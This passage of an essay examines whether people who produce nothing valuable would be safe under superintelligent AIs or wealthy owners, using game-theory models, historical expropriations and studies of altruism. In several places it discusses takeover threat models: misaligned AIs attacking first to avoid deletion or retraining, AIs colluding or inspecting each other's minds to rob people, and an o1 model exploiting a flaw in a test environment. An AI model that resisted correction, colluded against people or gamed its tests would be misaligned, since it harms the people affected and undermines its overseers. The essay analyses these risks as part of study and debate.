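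Finally, the superintelligence gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no long-term interest in keeping people productive. Thompson borrows the solution from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only what they need to live, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. A superintelligence that wants more zinc must then pay in advance and wait for people to produce it. It will do so if

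b ≥ I/E

where E is the value of the trade to it, I is what it would get by ignoring people and doing something else, and b is the fraction of the trade's value that remains after the wait. If the trade is worth 50 and the alternative is worth 30, it pays as long as waiting costs it no more than 40 per cent of the value.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if the superintelligence is impatient and people cannot punish it and have nowhere else to go. He argues that even a superintelligence that enslaved people would have reason to feed them, educate them and give them medical care if this made them more productive. American slave owners had the same reason, yet they fed enslaved children badly until the children were old enough to work.

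### When machines can use the same land

These four protections depend on people producing something the superintelligence wants. Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote about comparative advantage, arguing that even if the superintelligence were better at making zinc, it might have more valuable things to do, such as designing spacecraft. But the man on the shared island had a comparative advantage in staples and still starved, because his work was worth less than the material he used.

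Suppose people in some territory produce 100 a year and their ruler, who may be a person or a superintelligence, takes 40. The ruler does not care about them at all but is patient, valuing next year's goods at 95 per cent of this year's. Taking 40 every year is then worth 40/0.05, or 800, to the ruler today. If the ruler seized all 100 at once, people would have little left to work with, and the ruler might get only 10 a year afterwards. The initial 100 and the later payments would together be worth 290, so the ruler is much better off taxing people. Seizing everything would be better only if the ruler valued next year's goods at less than two thirds of this year's.

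Then machines become available that could use people's land and energy to yield 60 a year after upkeep. Replacing people with them is worth 60/0.05, or 1,200, to the ruler. Seizing the 100 first and installing the machines the following year is worth more, 1,240. In Thompson's formula, s has risen from 10 to 60, so the ruler would tax people only if d were at least 1.5. He would have to value next year's goods more than this year's, so no ordinary amount of patience on his part can protect people.

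Patience can even work against the people. Suppose the machines cost 300 to build and would bring the ruler 20 a year more than the tax of 40. The patient ruler values that extra income at 400, so he builds them. A ruler who valued next year's goods at only 90 per cent of this year's would value the extra income at 200 and keep the people.

People might save themselves by accepting a higher tax. If they need 30 to live and would still produce 100 when left with only that, the ruler can take 70, which is more than the machines would give him. They survive on half of what they used to keep. But if better machines yield 80, no tax that people could survive would match them. People would then use land and energy worth 80 and food worth 30, a total of 110, to produce 100.

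A selfish ruler therefore protects people only while their output is worth more than all the resources they use, including what those resources would yield if used for something else. In the example, people worked as hard and produced as much as before, but they lost their protection because the land they occupied became more valuable for another purpose.

Thompson mentions a self-sufficient superintelligence only in his conclusion. He writes that it would have little reason to steal but might do great damage as a side effect of its projects, and that people could pay it to stop. Payment would work only if people had something it wanted and couldn't simply take.

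Thompson therefore disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues less about rivalry than about whether people will keep producing more than they use. If they do, rulers gain by attracting them, and rivalry should push the tax below 40. If they don't, no ruler with the new machines will admit a refugee who would pay less than the machines yield, so people everywhere lose the option of leaving at about the same time.

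Rivalry also threatens any ruler who, out of kindness, would keep people rather than replace them with machines. If he keeps taking 40 from his people while his neighbour gets 60 from machines, the neighbour can afford an army 50% larger. A kind ruler without rivals would give up the same 20 a year, but without losing his territory. People who produce less than they use would therefore be safest under a single ruler who cared about them. If he didn't care, being the only ruler would give him no reason to keep them alive.

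### Rivals who fight over territory

Useful people can suffer from rivalry too, if rulers fight over them instead of bidding for them. The ruler in the earlier example can take 40 a year from people, or seize 100 at once and get 10 a year afterwards. If each year a rival might conquer his territory and leave him with nothing, future taxes are worth less to him. Once the chance of conquest rises above about 30 per cent a year, he does better to seize the 100 immediately, however patient he is.

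Thompson's fourth situation can arise in this way, when many superintelligences have shaky claims to the same people. His second and third protections can therefore undermine each other. People have somewhere to go only if there are several rulers, but each ruler needs to feel secure to take a long view. Moving may also be dangerous if rulers treat it as betrayal, as Memeskia's followers found when France's allies destroyed their town at Pickawillany. Rivalry helps people most when rulers can win them over but cannot easily conquer one another.

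### Will there be rivals?

Some economists and lawyers expect a few companies, or only one, to control advanced AI. Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than two could. Training a leading model is very expensive but answering each question is cheap, so the largest firm can spread the training cost over the most customers. It may also collect the most data from users and improve its model faster. Narechania and Sitaraman wrote in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that one or a few firms already control parts of the AI supply chain.

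Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, arguing that the training cost matters relative to the size of the market. GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion to train, while OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. A market of that size can support several firms that each pay for their own training.

Catching up is also much cheaper than leading. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a much better model that cost just over $5 million to train, not counting the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match a billion-dollar model two years later for about $125 million.

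They also think that user data has become less important. Developers now improve their models largely by having them practise on hard problems whose answers a computer can check, which doesn't require many customers. And customers may pay for several models because each is better at different things. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, even though Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, when it had plenty of money and computers and had invented the design behind today's language models.

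This is good evidence against a lasting monopoly in selling AI models, but power over outsiders may depend on other things. Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their main argument and accept that those markets look more concentrated. A six-month lead matters little to a customer who can wait for a cheaper model, but it could matter a great deal to an army or to a company whose AI was rapidly improving itself. The leader might also keep its best system for its own use, leaving rivals no product to undercut.

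Competition between AI companies also does not ensure that ordinary people receive the gains. Goldstein and Salib sketch a future in which four companies each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only 1 per cent as profit, because rivals force their prices down. The benefits then go to whoever buys the AI, or to a monopoly supplier further up the supply chain. Low prices help people as customers but can also lead to more of them losing their jobs. In the layoff example with seven firms, if competition cut the cost of an AI worker from 30 to 10, the firms would replace 85 per cent of their staff instead of 65 per cent.

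Several AI companies may also operate under one government with one army. People could then choose between chatbots but have no other government to turn to.

### Could the rivals collude?

Having many rivals helps people only if the rivals compete. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to collude without anyone telling them to. Rulers who compete for people would have strong reasons to collude too.

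Suppose two rulers each have half of a population that produces 100 a year. Full competition would push their total take down to 10, or 5 each. If they agree to take 40 in total, each gets 20. Either could break the agreement by taking slightly less, which would attract nearly everyone and bring in about 39 for one year, but competition would then return and leave each with 5 a year. Each ruler does better by keeping the agreement if they value next year's goods at 56 per cent or more of this year's. With ten rulers, the threshold rises to about 92 per cent. The ruler in the earlier example, who values next year's goods at 95 per cent of this year's, would be patient enough to collude even with nine others.

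The patience that stops a lone superintelligence from seizing everything also helps several of them collude to keep people's share low. Collusion might be harder in practice, because each superintelligence has to see what the others are taking, and a newcomer could undercut them all. But superintelligences might be very good at monitoring one another.

The rivals might not be separate parties. Arbel and colleagues point out that a swarm of AI agents can consist of copies of one model with one set of goals. If the copies' goal is to get something done, no matter which of them does it, they can cooperate as if they were a single agent. If each copy's goal is to do it itself, they will compete for money and computing power even though they are identical. A market with a million AI sellers could therefore have a million competitors or function as a single seller. Arbel and colleagues suggest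 that governments could require developers to train their models in different ways so that the models don't all have the same goals.

They also think cooperation among AI systems could protect people from a single dangerous AI. If many AI-run companies profit from trade and from a legal system that protects it, they have a reason to act together against one that goes rogue. But companies that can monitor each other and punish lawbreaking could also punish a member for offering people a better deal.

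## Would law and property rights protect people who have nothing to offer?

Most retired people produce nothing that anyone buys, and few could defend their homes by force, but they still keep their houses and savings. The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could live much the same way in an economy run by machines far more capable than they are.

Hanson asks us to imagine having to move to another country. We would want cheap goods, a demand for our skills, and protection from theft and violence. Few of us would look for a nation of weak and stupid people, or study surveys of what its citizens value. A retiree would care less about the demand for her skills but just as much about cheap goods and safety. Hanson expects people to have few skills worth selling in the long run, so he thinks they should choose as the retiree does. He thinks it matters most that the machines settle disputes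 with people under the same law that they use among themselves. If they do, he expects that even a small income from the machines' rich economy should pay for a comfortable life.

Hanson argues in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that people worry too much about whether machines will share their values. He says trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between strangers who disagree about a great deal, provided they can understand and predict one another. He accepts that war and theft remain dangers, but thinks that if property rights stay secure, modest savings today could support many descendants.

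This helps only people who have savings. Clara, who owned nothing in the three-person economy, would also need a law that gave her an income. The comparison with retirement leaves out some reasons pensioners are safe today. Workers expect to grow old themselves, and many pensioners have votes and working children. A machine will never grow old as a human does, so it would need some other reason to respect the property of people it could easily rob.

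### Why the strong might obey the law

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, doubted Hanson's claim at first but came to think it was partly right. If one powerful AI faced one person, it would take his property whenever it could make much better use of it. Grace points out that this changes when there are many powerful agents, because they also have to worry about one another.

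Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants, and repeated fighting harms everybody. The powerful can avoid this by agreeing to side with whoever is attacked. A thief then faces all the others together, even if the victim is helpless. People with no power are safe as long as the agreement covers them and most of the powerful keep to it.

A power that wants to break the agreement has to recruit enough allies to form a majority without being reported. Suppose all the powers are equally strong, and each one the plotter approaches has a 20 per cent chance of reporting the plot. With three powers, the plotter needs one ally and has an 80 per cent chance of not being reported. With ten, it needs five allies and the chance falls to 33 per cent. With a hundred, it needs fifty, and the chance is about 1 in 70,000.

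Even a plot that was sure to succeed might not attract supporters. Once a majority has robbed one group, its members know that the others are willing to rob and that any of them could be next. Suppose that ten AIs own 90 units of property each and people own 100 units between them. If the AIs seize the people's property and share it equally, each AI will own 100 units. Suppose also that a later attack on any AI would destroy all its property, leaving nothing for the attackers. An AI then gains on average from joining the first seizure only if its chance of being attacked later is below 10 per cent.

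In this example, the break-even risk always equals people's share of all property.

| People's share of all property | What each AI owns before the seizure | What each AI owns after it | Seizure pays if the risk of being next is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 100 | 10% |
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 1% |

AIs would therefore gain most from a seizure early on, while people still own nearly everything. If the law survived until people owned only 1 per cent, seizing that share would hardly be worth even a small risk. This supports Hanson's hope for a modest retirement, but not the hope that people will keep most of what they own now.

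Grace warns that a clear dividing line between groups would weaken both protections. If every AI expects the others to side with AIs against people, a plotter doesn't need to recruit anyone in secret. And if people are the only group on the other side, AIs can rob them without any other group looking like the obvious next victim. Grace therefore wants many kinds of machines and mixtures of human and machine, with trade and friendship between them. She thinks separate legal systems for people and machines would be a terrible mistake. Hanson similarly advises people to live among the machines and share institutions with them.

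### Could rights for AIs make people safer?

Under today's law, people own AI systems, which own nothing themselves. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs with property would have a reason to preserve the legal system. Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop a similar idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety*.

Salib and Goldstein consider AIs that are misaligned and about as capable as people, strong enough to resist control but not certain to win a fight. If a company finds its AI using company computers to pursue a goal the company doesn't share, it will want to delete or retrain the AI. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to strike first. They represent the conflict as a game with illustrative payoffs, in which all people are one player and all AIs are the other.

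| Under present law | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **People leave AIs alone** | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AIs leave people alone, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If the AIs attack, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better for people in both cases, and the same is true for the AIs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

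In the model, giving AIs a legal right not to be deleted would prevent conflict only under some conditions. People would still make the AIs work for them, but would treat them less harshly. The AIs must receive more than 1,000, or they would do better to rebel. People must keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AIs alone, and the AIs would then attack. If exploiting AIs yields 5,000, a split of 1,500 for the AIs and 3,500 for people meets both conditions, but if it yields only 3,999, no split does. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that AIs would believe a promise to honor the right, because people would gain by breaking it.

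"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Courts could not enforce an agreement against taking over the world, since the winner would control the courts. But they could enforce ordinary bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time. In the paper's model, each completed trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful surprise attack.

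| With economic rights for AIs | AIs attack | AIs keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **People keep trading** | People 0, AIs 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, but it still does best by attacking if it expects an attack, so fear alone could start a war. Salib and Goldstein think passing the law would help calm this fear by showing AIs that people intended to cooperate. It would also give AIs something to lose, so governments could fine them for buying weapons or for improving themselves without permission.

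The figure of 1,667 trades does not account for the time they take. Salib and Goldstein write that allowing for this would generally just mean more trades, but even an endless series may not be enough. If d is the value of the next trade relative to the present one, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. Both sides could discount the future by almost 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace if they traded once a day, but by only 0.7 per cent if they traded once a month. The patient ruler in the earlier examples, who discounted the future by 5 per cent a year, would keep trading if the trades were daily and attack if they were monthly.

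The trades also have to be worth something to the AIs, which is a more serious problem for people with nothing to offer. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would otherwise fail. They hope that comparative advantage will keep people useful, but whether it does depends on what is scarce, as on the shared island. AIs short of computer chips might hire people to maintain their machines, but AIs short of energy would not.

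People who can't produce anything might still be able to do damage. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting and should accept any peace that gives it more. If the AIs instead have a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy 1 per cent, they can expect about 98 per cent from fighting, so people could hope to keep almost 2 per cent. This might be plenty in a huge economy, but that share falls to nothing if the AIs are certain to win and the war would destroy nothing. The AIs must also believe that people would really fight, as with punishment in Thompson's model.

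Treating each side as a single player hides another danger, that some members may profit from theft that hurts their side as a whole, as in one of Salib and Goldstein's own examples. The Portuguese Inquisition concentrated on wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took all the property of those it convicted. Foreign merchants became reluctant to lend to Portuguese traders, because they could not recover a loan once the Inquisition imprisoned the borrower. Portugal as a whole lost valuable trade, but the Inquisition kept the confiscated property and used it to find more victims. A company or government might likewise rob people whose trade was valuable, if it could keep the gains while others bore most of the loss.

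### Could AIs have a law of their own?

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to arguments like Hanson's. They expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it. They think one AI might dominate the rest, or several might build a joint successor to pursue all their goals. Law would not restrain an AI stronger than everyone else combined, as Grace also accepts.

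Even if many AIs did need law, Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for it to cover people. Animals can't resist us, and our property law covers them only where we choose to protect them. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from his hens doesn't conclude that the farmer will rob his neighbours. An AI could likewise take people's property without making other AIs distrust it.

Unlike hens, which never owned anything under human law, people start out owning nearly everything, so machines that wanted to exclude them would have to change the existing rules. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this advantage would last. They imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and let the mice decide policy by running across a board marked with the options. They predict that the city's human residents would soon hold almost all the real power, though nobody could say exactly how.

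These comparisons show that law can leave out the helpless, but they don't show how likely it is to stop protecting people it already covers. Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger argument when they suggest that AIs may be able to inspect one another's minds. A plotter could then find allies without approaching anyone who would report it, and the allies could check that none of them planned to rob another AI afterwards. That would remove both fears on which Grace's argument depends. People could not join these agreements because they could not tell an honest AI design from one that would cheat them.

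The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why Hanson is so confident that AIs will behave well. One reason is that Hanson expects companies to design AIs for jobs that people do now, and so expects them to think and act roughly as people do. Carlsmith thinks this inference is hasty, because an AI could do a human job very well without having human values. He also thinks Hanson takes for granted that the law will still restrain AIs once they hold most of the military power.

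Grace thinks that human compassion and conformity probably help keep the law stable, but that the difficulty of organising a plot and the fear of being the next victim would affect any agent with something to lose. A comment on Carlsmith's essay adds that AIs might not see themselves as one side. Clever people could unite against everyone else, but they don't, because they have little in common besides being clever. Much therefore depends on whether being an AI matters to AIs as nationality and religion have mattered to people.

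### How majorities have robbed minorities by law

Grace suggested testing her argument on groups that most people would not mind robbing. Native Americans in the late nineteenth century are a good example, because settlers wanted their land and had little use for their labour. The 1890 census counted about 250,000 Native Americans in a country of 63 million, and most of them could not vote. Treaties guaranteed their reservations.

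The General Allotment Act of 1887 allowed the government to divide Native reservations into private farms, typically 160 acres for the head of a family. The government then opened much of the remaining land to settlers. At first the new owners could not sell their farms, but officials increasingly lifted this restriction, and many families lost their land through debt, unpaid taxes or fraud. By 1934, when Congress ended the policy, Native landholdings had fallen from about 138 million acres to 48 million.

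An 1867 treaty required three quarters of the adult men of the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache to approve any transfer of their shared reservation. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued, saying Congress had opened the land to settlers without enough valid signatures. In 1903, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override the treaty. Because the line was racial, the majority could break Native people's property rights without weakening its own. White farmers had little reason to fear that they would be next, and the courts continued to enforce their deeds, including deeds to land that had recently belonged to Native people.

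Legal equality and integration did not protect Germany's Jews from the Nazi government, though they might have seemed to in early 1933. The country's roughly 500,000 Jews, less than 1 per cent of the population, were citizens who lived and traded among other Germans and had the same property rights, much as Hanson and Grace recommend for people and machines. From 1935 the government classified people as Jewish mainly by how many Jewish grandparents they had. By the spring of 1938, more than half of the roughly 100,000 Jewish businesses had closed or passed to non-Jewish owners.

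After the pogrom of November 1938, the government imposed a tax that eventually took 25 per cent of all but the smallest Jewish fortunes. Wealthier emigrants paid another 25 per cent under a 1931 law that an earlier government had introduced to keep money in the country. By autumn 1939, a state bank exchanged emigrants' remaining marks for foreign currency at only about 4 per cent of their value. A family that began with 100,000 marks could end up abroad with the equivalent of about 2,250 marks. Many ordinary Germans profited as well. The historian Frank Bajohr estimates that at least 100,000 people in and around Hamburg bought confiscated Jewish belongings at wartime auctions.

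Marriage to a non-Jew protected some Jews in Nazi Germany. The regime treated many Jews with non-Jewish spouses less harshly, and some Jewish husbands could transfer property to their wives. By late 1944, nearly all the Jews still living openly in Germany were married to non-Jews. Ties to non-Jewish friends, customers and business partners seldom saved other Jews.

These cases count less against Grace's argument than against Hanson's advice. Power in the United States was widely spread, but nearly everyone who held it was white. In Germany, one party had taken control of the police and crushed its organised opponents before it took most of the Jews' property, so no coalition remained to punish it. Both cases are famous because the law failed, so we can't infer from them how often it succeeds. Many unpopular minorities have kept their property for generations.

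### What law needs if nobody cares

Law can protect people without relying on anyone's goodwill only if many separate parties can enforce it. Having many AI companies is not enough if one government controls the only army, or if most of the AIs are copies of one model with the same goals. An AI with a little kindness might still protect people in those cases, but they would be relying on its kindness rather than on the law.

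It must also be hard to single people out. Suppose a government supports people without work through a special payment for humans. The powerful could cancel it without touching any rule that protects their own property. If those people instead owned shares in the same funds as the powerful, under the same rules, it would be harder to rob them without alarming other shareholders. The German example shows that shared rules don't guarantee protection, because a strong enough government can invent a new category and tax it. But each new category takes time to define and enforce, which gives opponents a chance to act if they still have any power.

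Finally, the powerful have to lose more by breaking the law than they gain. People with nothing to offer can't cause that loss by refusing to work or trade, so it has to come from other powerful parties or from damage that people could still do in a fight. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would help by giving AIs property to lose, but it would also let AIs accumulate the wealth and weapons that might eventually make people's resistance harmless. Salib and Goldstein think the risk is worth taking because, in their model, the alternative is an early war. Someone who thinks people can keep control of AIs without granting them rights has much less reason to take it.

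## How much do the powerful care about outsiders, and would a little care be enough?

If people have nothing to offer and the law doesn't protect them, they depend on somebody caring about them. In an economy much richer than today's, even a little concern might be enough. Writers on AI disagree about how much concern to expect, partly because some are thinking of rich people and others of AI systems.

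### Who expects the powerful to care?

The blogger Scott Alexander comes closest to treating care as reliable. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he tells readers that "you'll be fine" even if a few oligarchs own everything. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has promised 10 per cent of his wealth to the less fortunate, so Alexander's worst case is that the reader owns a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. The moon is a joke, but the argument is serious, and it assumes that the oligarchs still control their AI. Elsewhere on Astral Codex Ten he is more cautious. He thinks the future may have less redistribution than the present, but that a tiny amount plus private charity might let the poor "live like kings".

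Drago and Laine write in *The Intelligence Curse* that "powerful actors", meaning states and companies, "don't care about you out of the goodness of their heart". *The benevolence of the butcher* takes the same view of the people who own the machines, and describes modern prosperity as "not born of disinterested generosity". It says some companies might share their profits, just as some now pay their workers more than they have to, but expects these to remain exceptions.

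Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect the powerful not to care about outsiders, but they are writing about AI systems. If superintelligences don't care about people, Yudkowsky says, "they will not spare just a little sunlight to keep Earth alive". Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a truly indifferent AI would destroy all life that came from Earth. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems may well care about people slightly, but he still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent.

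Some writers are nearly as doubtful about people. *Against the permanent underclass* rejects the hope that Elon Musk will become so rich that he gives everyone a high income out of kindness. It quotes another writer who sees no reason for the rich to change "just because wealth increases by another 10x or 100x".

### The price of looking after everyone

Giving all 8.2 billion people $15,000 a year, slightly less than the American government's poverty line for a person living alone, would cost $123 trillion, about as much as the whole world now produces in a year. The payments would take a tenth of output if it grew tenfold, and a hundredth if it grew a hundredfold. The case for thinking that slight altruism is enough is that the owners of the machines could then support everyone else and hardly notice the expense.

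The calculation depends on $15,000 still buying what it buys now. If owners bid up land and energy until food and housing cost ten times as much, the bill would be a tenth of output even after hundredfold growth.

It also assumes that people give more as they get richer. Whether they do depends on what else they want. Suppose Anna spends c on herself and gives g to outsiders, dividing her income in the way that satisfies her most. The formulas below describe three sets of preferences Anna might have. In all three, she cares about outsiders to some degree.

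| Anna's satisfaction | Her gift from an income of 1,000 | Her gift from an income of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ln c + 0.01 ln g | 10 | 990 |
| c + 10 ln g | 10 | 10 |
| ln c + 0.001 g | 0 | 99,000 |

In the top row, extra spending on herself and extra gifts both matter less to Anna the more there is of them, so she gives away about 1 per cent of any income. In the middle row, she values each extra unit for herself as much as the last, so she gives away 10 and keeps the rest, however rich she becomes. In the bottom row, extra spending on herself matters less as it grows while each extra unit given matters as much as the last, so she keeps 1,000 and gives away everything above it.

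The middle row looks unlikely if the very rich spend their wealth on things like mansions, which most people would get bored of buying. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that they may be buying longer lives instead. It responds to a scenario in which people own whole galaxies and can use the energy in them to keep their minds running. Someone with a thousand galaxies could then live about a thousand times as long as someone with one, so an owner who wanted more life might never feel that she had anything to spare.

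### Earth's sunlight and a billionaire's $77

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, answers people who think a superintelligence would leave us alone because the solar system is so large. He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky, so leaving a gap for our sunlight would mean giving up that fraction of the Sun's energy.

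The same fraction of $170 billion, which was roughly the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. Yudkowsky writes that he could spend the money on a very expensive cookie if he wanted to, but then he would be buying it mainly because he wanted it, not because he had $170 billion.

Yudkowsky argues against the idea that an AI might collect a moderate amount of energy and then stop. He thinks AI companies will keep training their systems to be more persistent, because persistent systems solve harder problems and make more money. He describes a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a piece of software, but the software had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test equipment, started the software itself and made it output the answer. He also points out that a lazy AI might build a more ambitious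 one to do its work.

The comparison with Arnault shows that wealth doesn't help outsiders if its owner doesn't care about them, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence wouldn't care at all. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, and adds that a superintelligence that did care wouldn't need a large solar system to help us. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all human bodies together need roughly 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

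Arnault also has a reason to refuse a stranger asking for $77 that might not apply to an AI. He could make only about two billion such gifts before he ran out of money, and he could spend $77 on far more than two billion things. To an AI that people had built and trained on their own writing, humanity would be a less random cause than that stranger is to Arnault. This doesn't show that the AI would like us.

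### Could an AI have a trace of kindness?

Christiano and Soares argued about this online in 2023. Christiano used "kindness" to mean the share of its resources that a mind would spend on helping weaker beings get what they want. He thought people would collectively spend much more than a millionth of theirs. People do kill cows, but he thought they do it because they benefit, and would not do it for an arbitrarily small benefit.

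Whether a little care would be enough depends on the share of its resources an AI devotes to kindness. Letting sunlight reach Earth would use about half a billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that devoted a billionth of its resources could do this. An AI that devoted only a trillionth would need a way to help that used less, such as storing records of people's brains. Christiano thought nobody would have to die if the share were a billionth.

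Christiano gave several reasons to expect this much. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have seen, and they have at least a little kindness. If a mind has many unrelated wishes, there is a good chance one of them is kind. Training would hardly penalize such a small wish and might even encourage it, because companies reward AI systems for treating people well and train them to imitate people. But he accepted that kindness would eventually disappear if developers kept training an AI on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap.

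Soares replied that an AI could care about people's wishes in many ways, most of which would turn out badly. It might grant any wish immediately, so that only the people most careful about what they wished for survived. Or it might prefer to do something similar to granting wishes instead. Soares said he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if he could spend the money on helping them grow into creatures that understood friendship. An AI might similarly prefer to improve us into something we would not recognise.

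Christiano answered that ordinary people who wanted to help someone would ask him first, and would notice that he didn't want to die. Soares then became somewhat more inclined to think that an AI would keep people alive and alter them to suit itself, but he still doubted that it would help them in the way they wanted.

Leaving our land and mines alone could mean a much larger loss for an impatient AI than for a patient one. An AI would start on Earth, so without those resources it might take longer to reach the rest of the solar system. If the delay were one month, an AI that planned to use the Sun for billions of years would lose almost nothing, but an AI that valued each year's output 5 per cent less than the previous year's would lose about 0.4 per cent of everything it expected to have. That is millions of times more than a billionth.

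A trace of kindness would achieve much less in a smaller economy. If world output grew a hundredfold and its owners gave away a millionth, each of the 8.2 billion people alive would receive $1.50 a year. Christiano's figures are reassuring only about a mind that has the resources of a star. Human owners of an economy on Earth would have to give away a share thousands of times larger.

### How kind are rich people in experiments?

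The economist Ray Fisman and three colleagues published an experiment on elites in 2015. They recruited 208 students at Yale Law School, whose graduates often become judges, politicians and partners in large law firms, and compared them with 309 Americans aged 40 or under. Each participant repeatedly divided real money with an anonymous stranger. Giving up a dollar sometimes brought the stranger only 10 cents and sometimes brought $10.

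More than 30 per cent of the law students kept nearly everything in every round, against roughly 15 per cent of the other Americans, according to an interview with Fisman in Boston University's *Why Money Flows Uphill*. The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015) reports that almost 80 per cent of the students put the total amount of money ahead of an even split, compared with just under half of the general sample. A person who cares only about the total gives away everything when each dollar given becomes $10 for the recipient, and nothing when it becomes 10 cents. Such a person would not favour moving a dollar from a billionaire to a hungry person if even a cent were lost on the way, because they ignore need.

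Over 90 per cent of the students described themselves as Democrats. Fisman and his co-author Daniel Markovits argue in Slate (2015) that American governments have done little about inequality because elites in both parties don't much mind it. The Practice doubts that the experiment can support such a broad conclusion. It also mentions that the groups in the middle, Berkeley undergraduates and well-paid graduates, were more likely to be selfish than the Yale students, so selfishness did not simply rise with status.

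In another experiment from 2015, Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy studied customers of a Dutch bank who had at least €1 million in their accounts. When they could split €100 with a poor stranger however they liked, the millionaires gave away about €71 on average, far more than people usually give in such games. They gave less when the stranger could reject the offer and leave both sides with nothing. If they had cared only about their own money, they should have given more to a stranger who could punish them. But €100 matters little to a millionaire, and these customers knew they were in a study.

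Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, avoided both problems. Wearing postal uniforms, they deliberately misdelivered envelopes to 180 rich households (average wealth about €2.5 million) and 180 poor ones (about €27,000) in a Dutch city. Each envelope visibly contained a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson and either a banknote or a bank transfer card that only the grandson could use. Rich households returned 81 per cent of the envelopes and poor households 38 per cent.

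Part of the gap came from need. Poor households returned fewer envelopes as the weeks passed after payday, and the banknotes tempted them more. But the rich also returned more of the envelopes that were worthless to the finder, 86 per cent against 48 per cent. When the researchers offered €20 for posting a letter in a separate test, rich households posted only 69 per cent. They were therefore more likely to help a boy get his grandfather's card than to earn €20 for themselves. Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only one kind of help in one city.

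These results contradict seven famous 2012 studies by the psychologist Paul Piff and colleagues, which found that upper-class people were more likely to cheat, lie and break traffic laws. In the last study, the difference disappeared when the researchers first prompted people to think about the benefits of greed. *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed* (Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues, 2017) repeated that part four times and found an effect close to zero. A later correction changed the sign of some other results but not this conclusion. *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* also found no evidence that higher-class people were more willing to deceive someone in an imagined negotiation, and in most of its samples they were less willing.

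The largest review so far combined 471 studies with 2.34 million participants and found that higher-class people are slightly more helpful, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025). The correlation was 0.065 for behaviour in public and 0.016 in private, as PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta-analysis* reports. Both are tiny. Class accounts for about 0.4 per cent of the variation in helpfulness even in public. The weaker correlation in private suggests that some of the extra help was for show.

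The experiments give little reason to think that the rich are worse than other people, and good reason to think that most of them will do a stranger a small favour. They don't show that an owner would give up 1 per cent of her income for strangers, though that might seem an equally small favour. No experiment has tested whether rich people would pay for strangers every year or give up power over them.

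### What countries and billionaires give

Foreign aid is a better test of care for outsiders, because the people who receive it can't vote in the countries that pay for it. According to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, its main donors gave $212 billion in 2024, or 0.33 per cent of their national income. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met the United Nations target of 0.7 per cent. Aid fell by 7 per cent from 2023 to 2024, and the OECD forecast a further fall of 9 to 17 per cent in 2025, the year the United States closed its main aid agency.

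OECD countries spend about a fifth of their output on pensions, health care and other social programmes at home, roughly 60 times the share they give abroad. Much of that domestic spending is taxpayers insuring themselves, so the gap exaggerates how much more they care about fellow citizens than about foreigners. But aid is partly self-interested too. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rises by 59 per cent when the country gets a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, and falls back when the country leaves.

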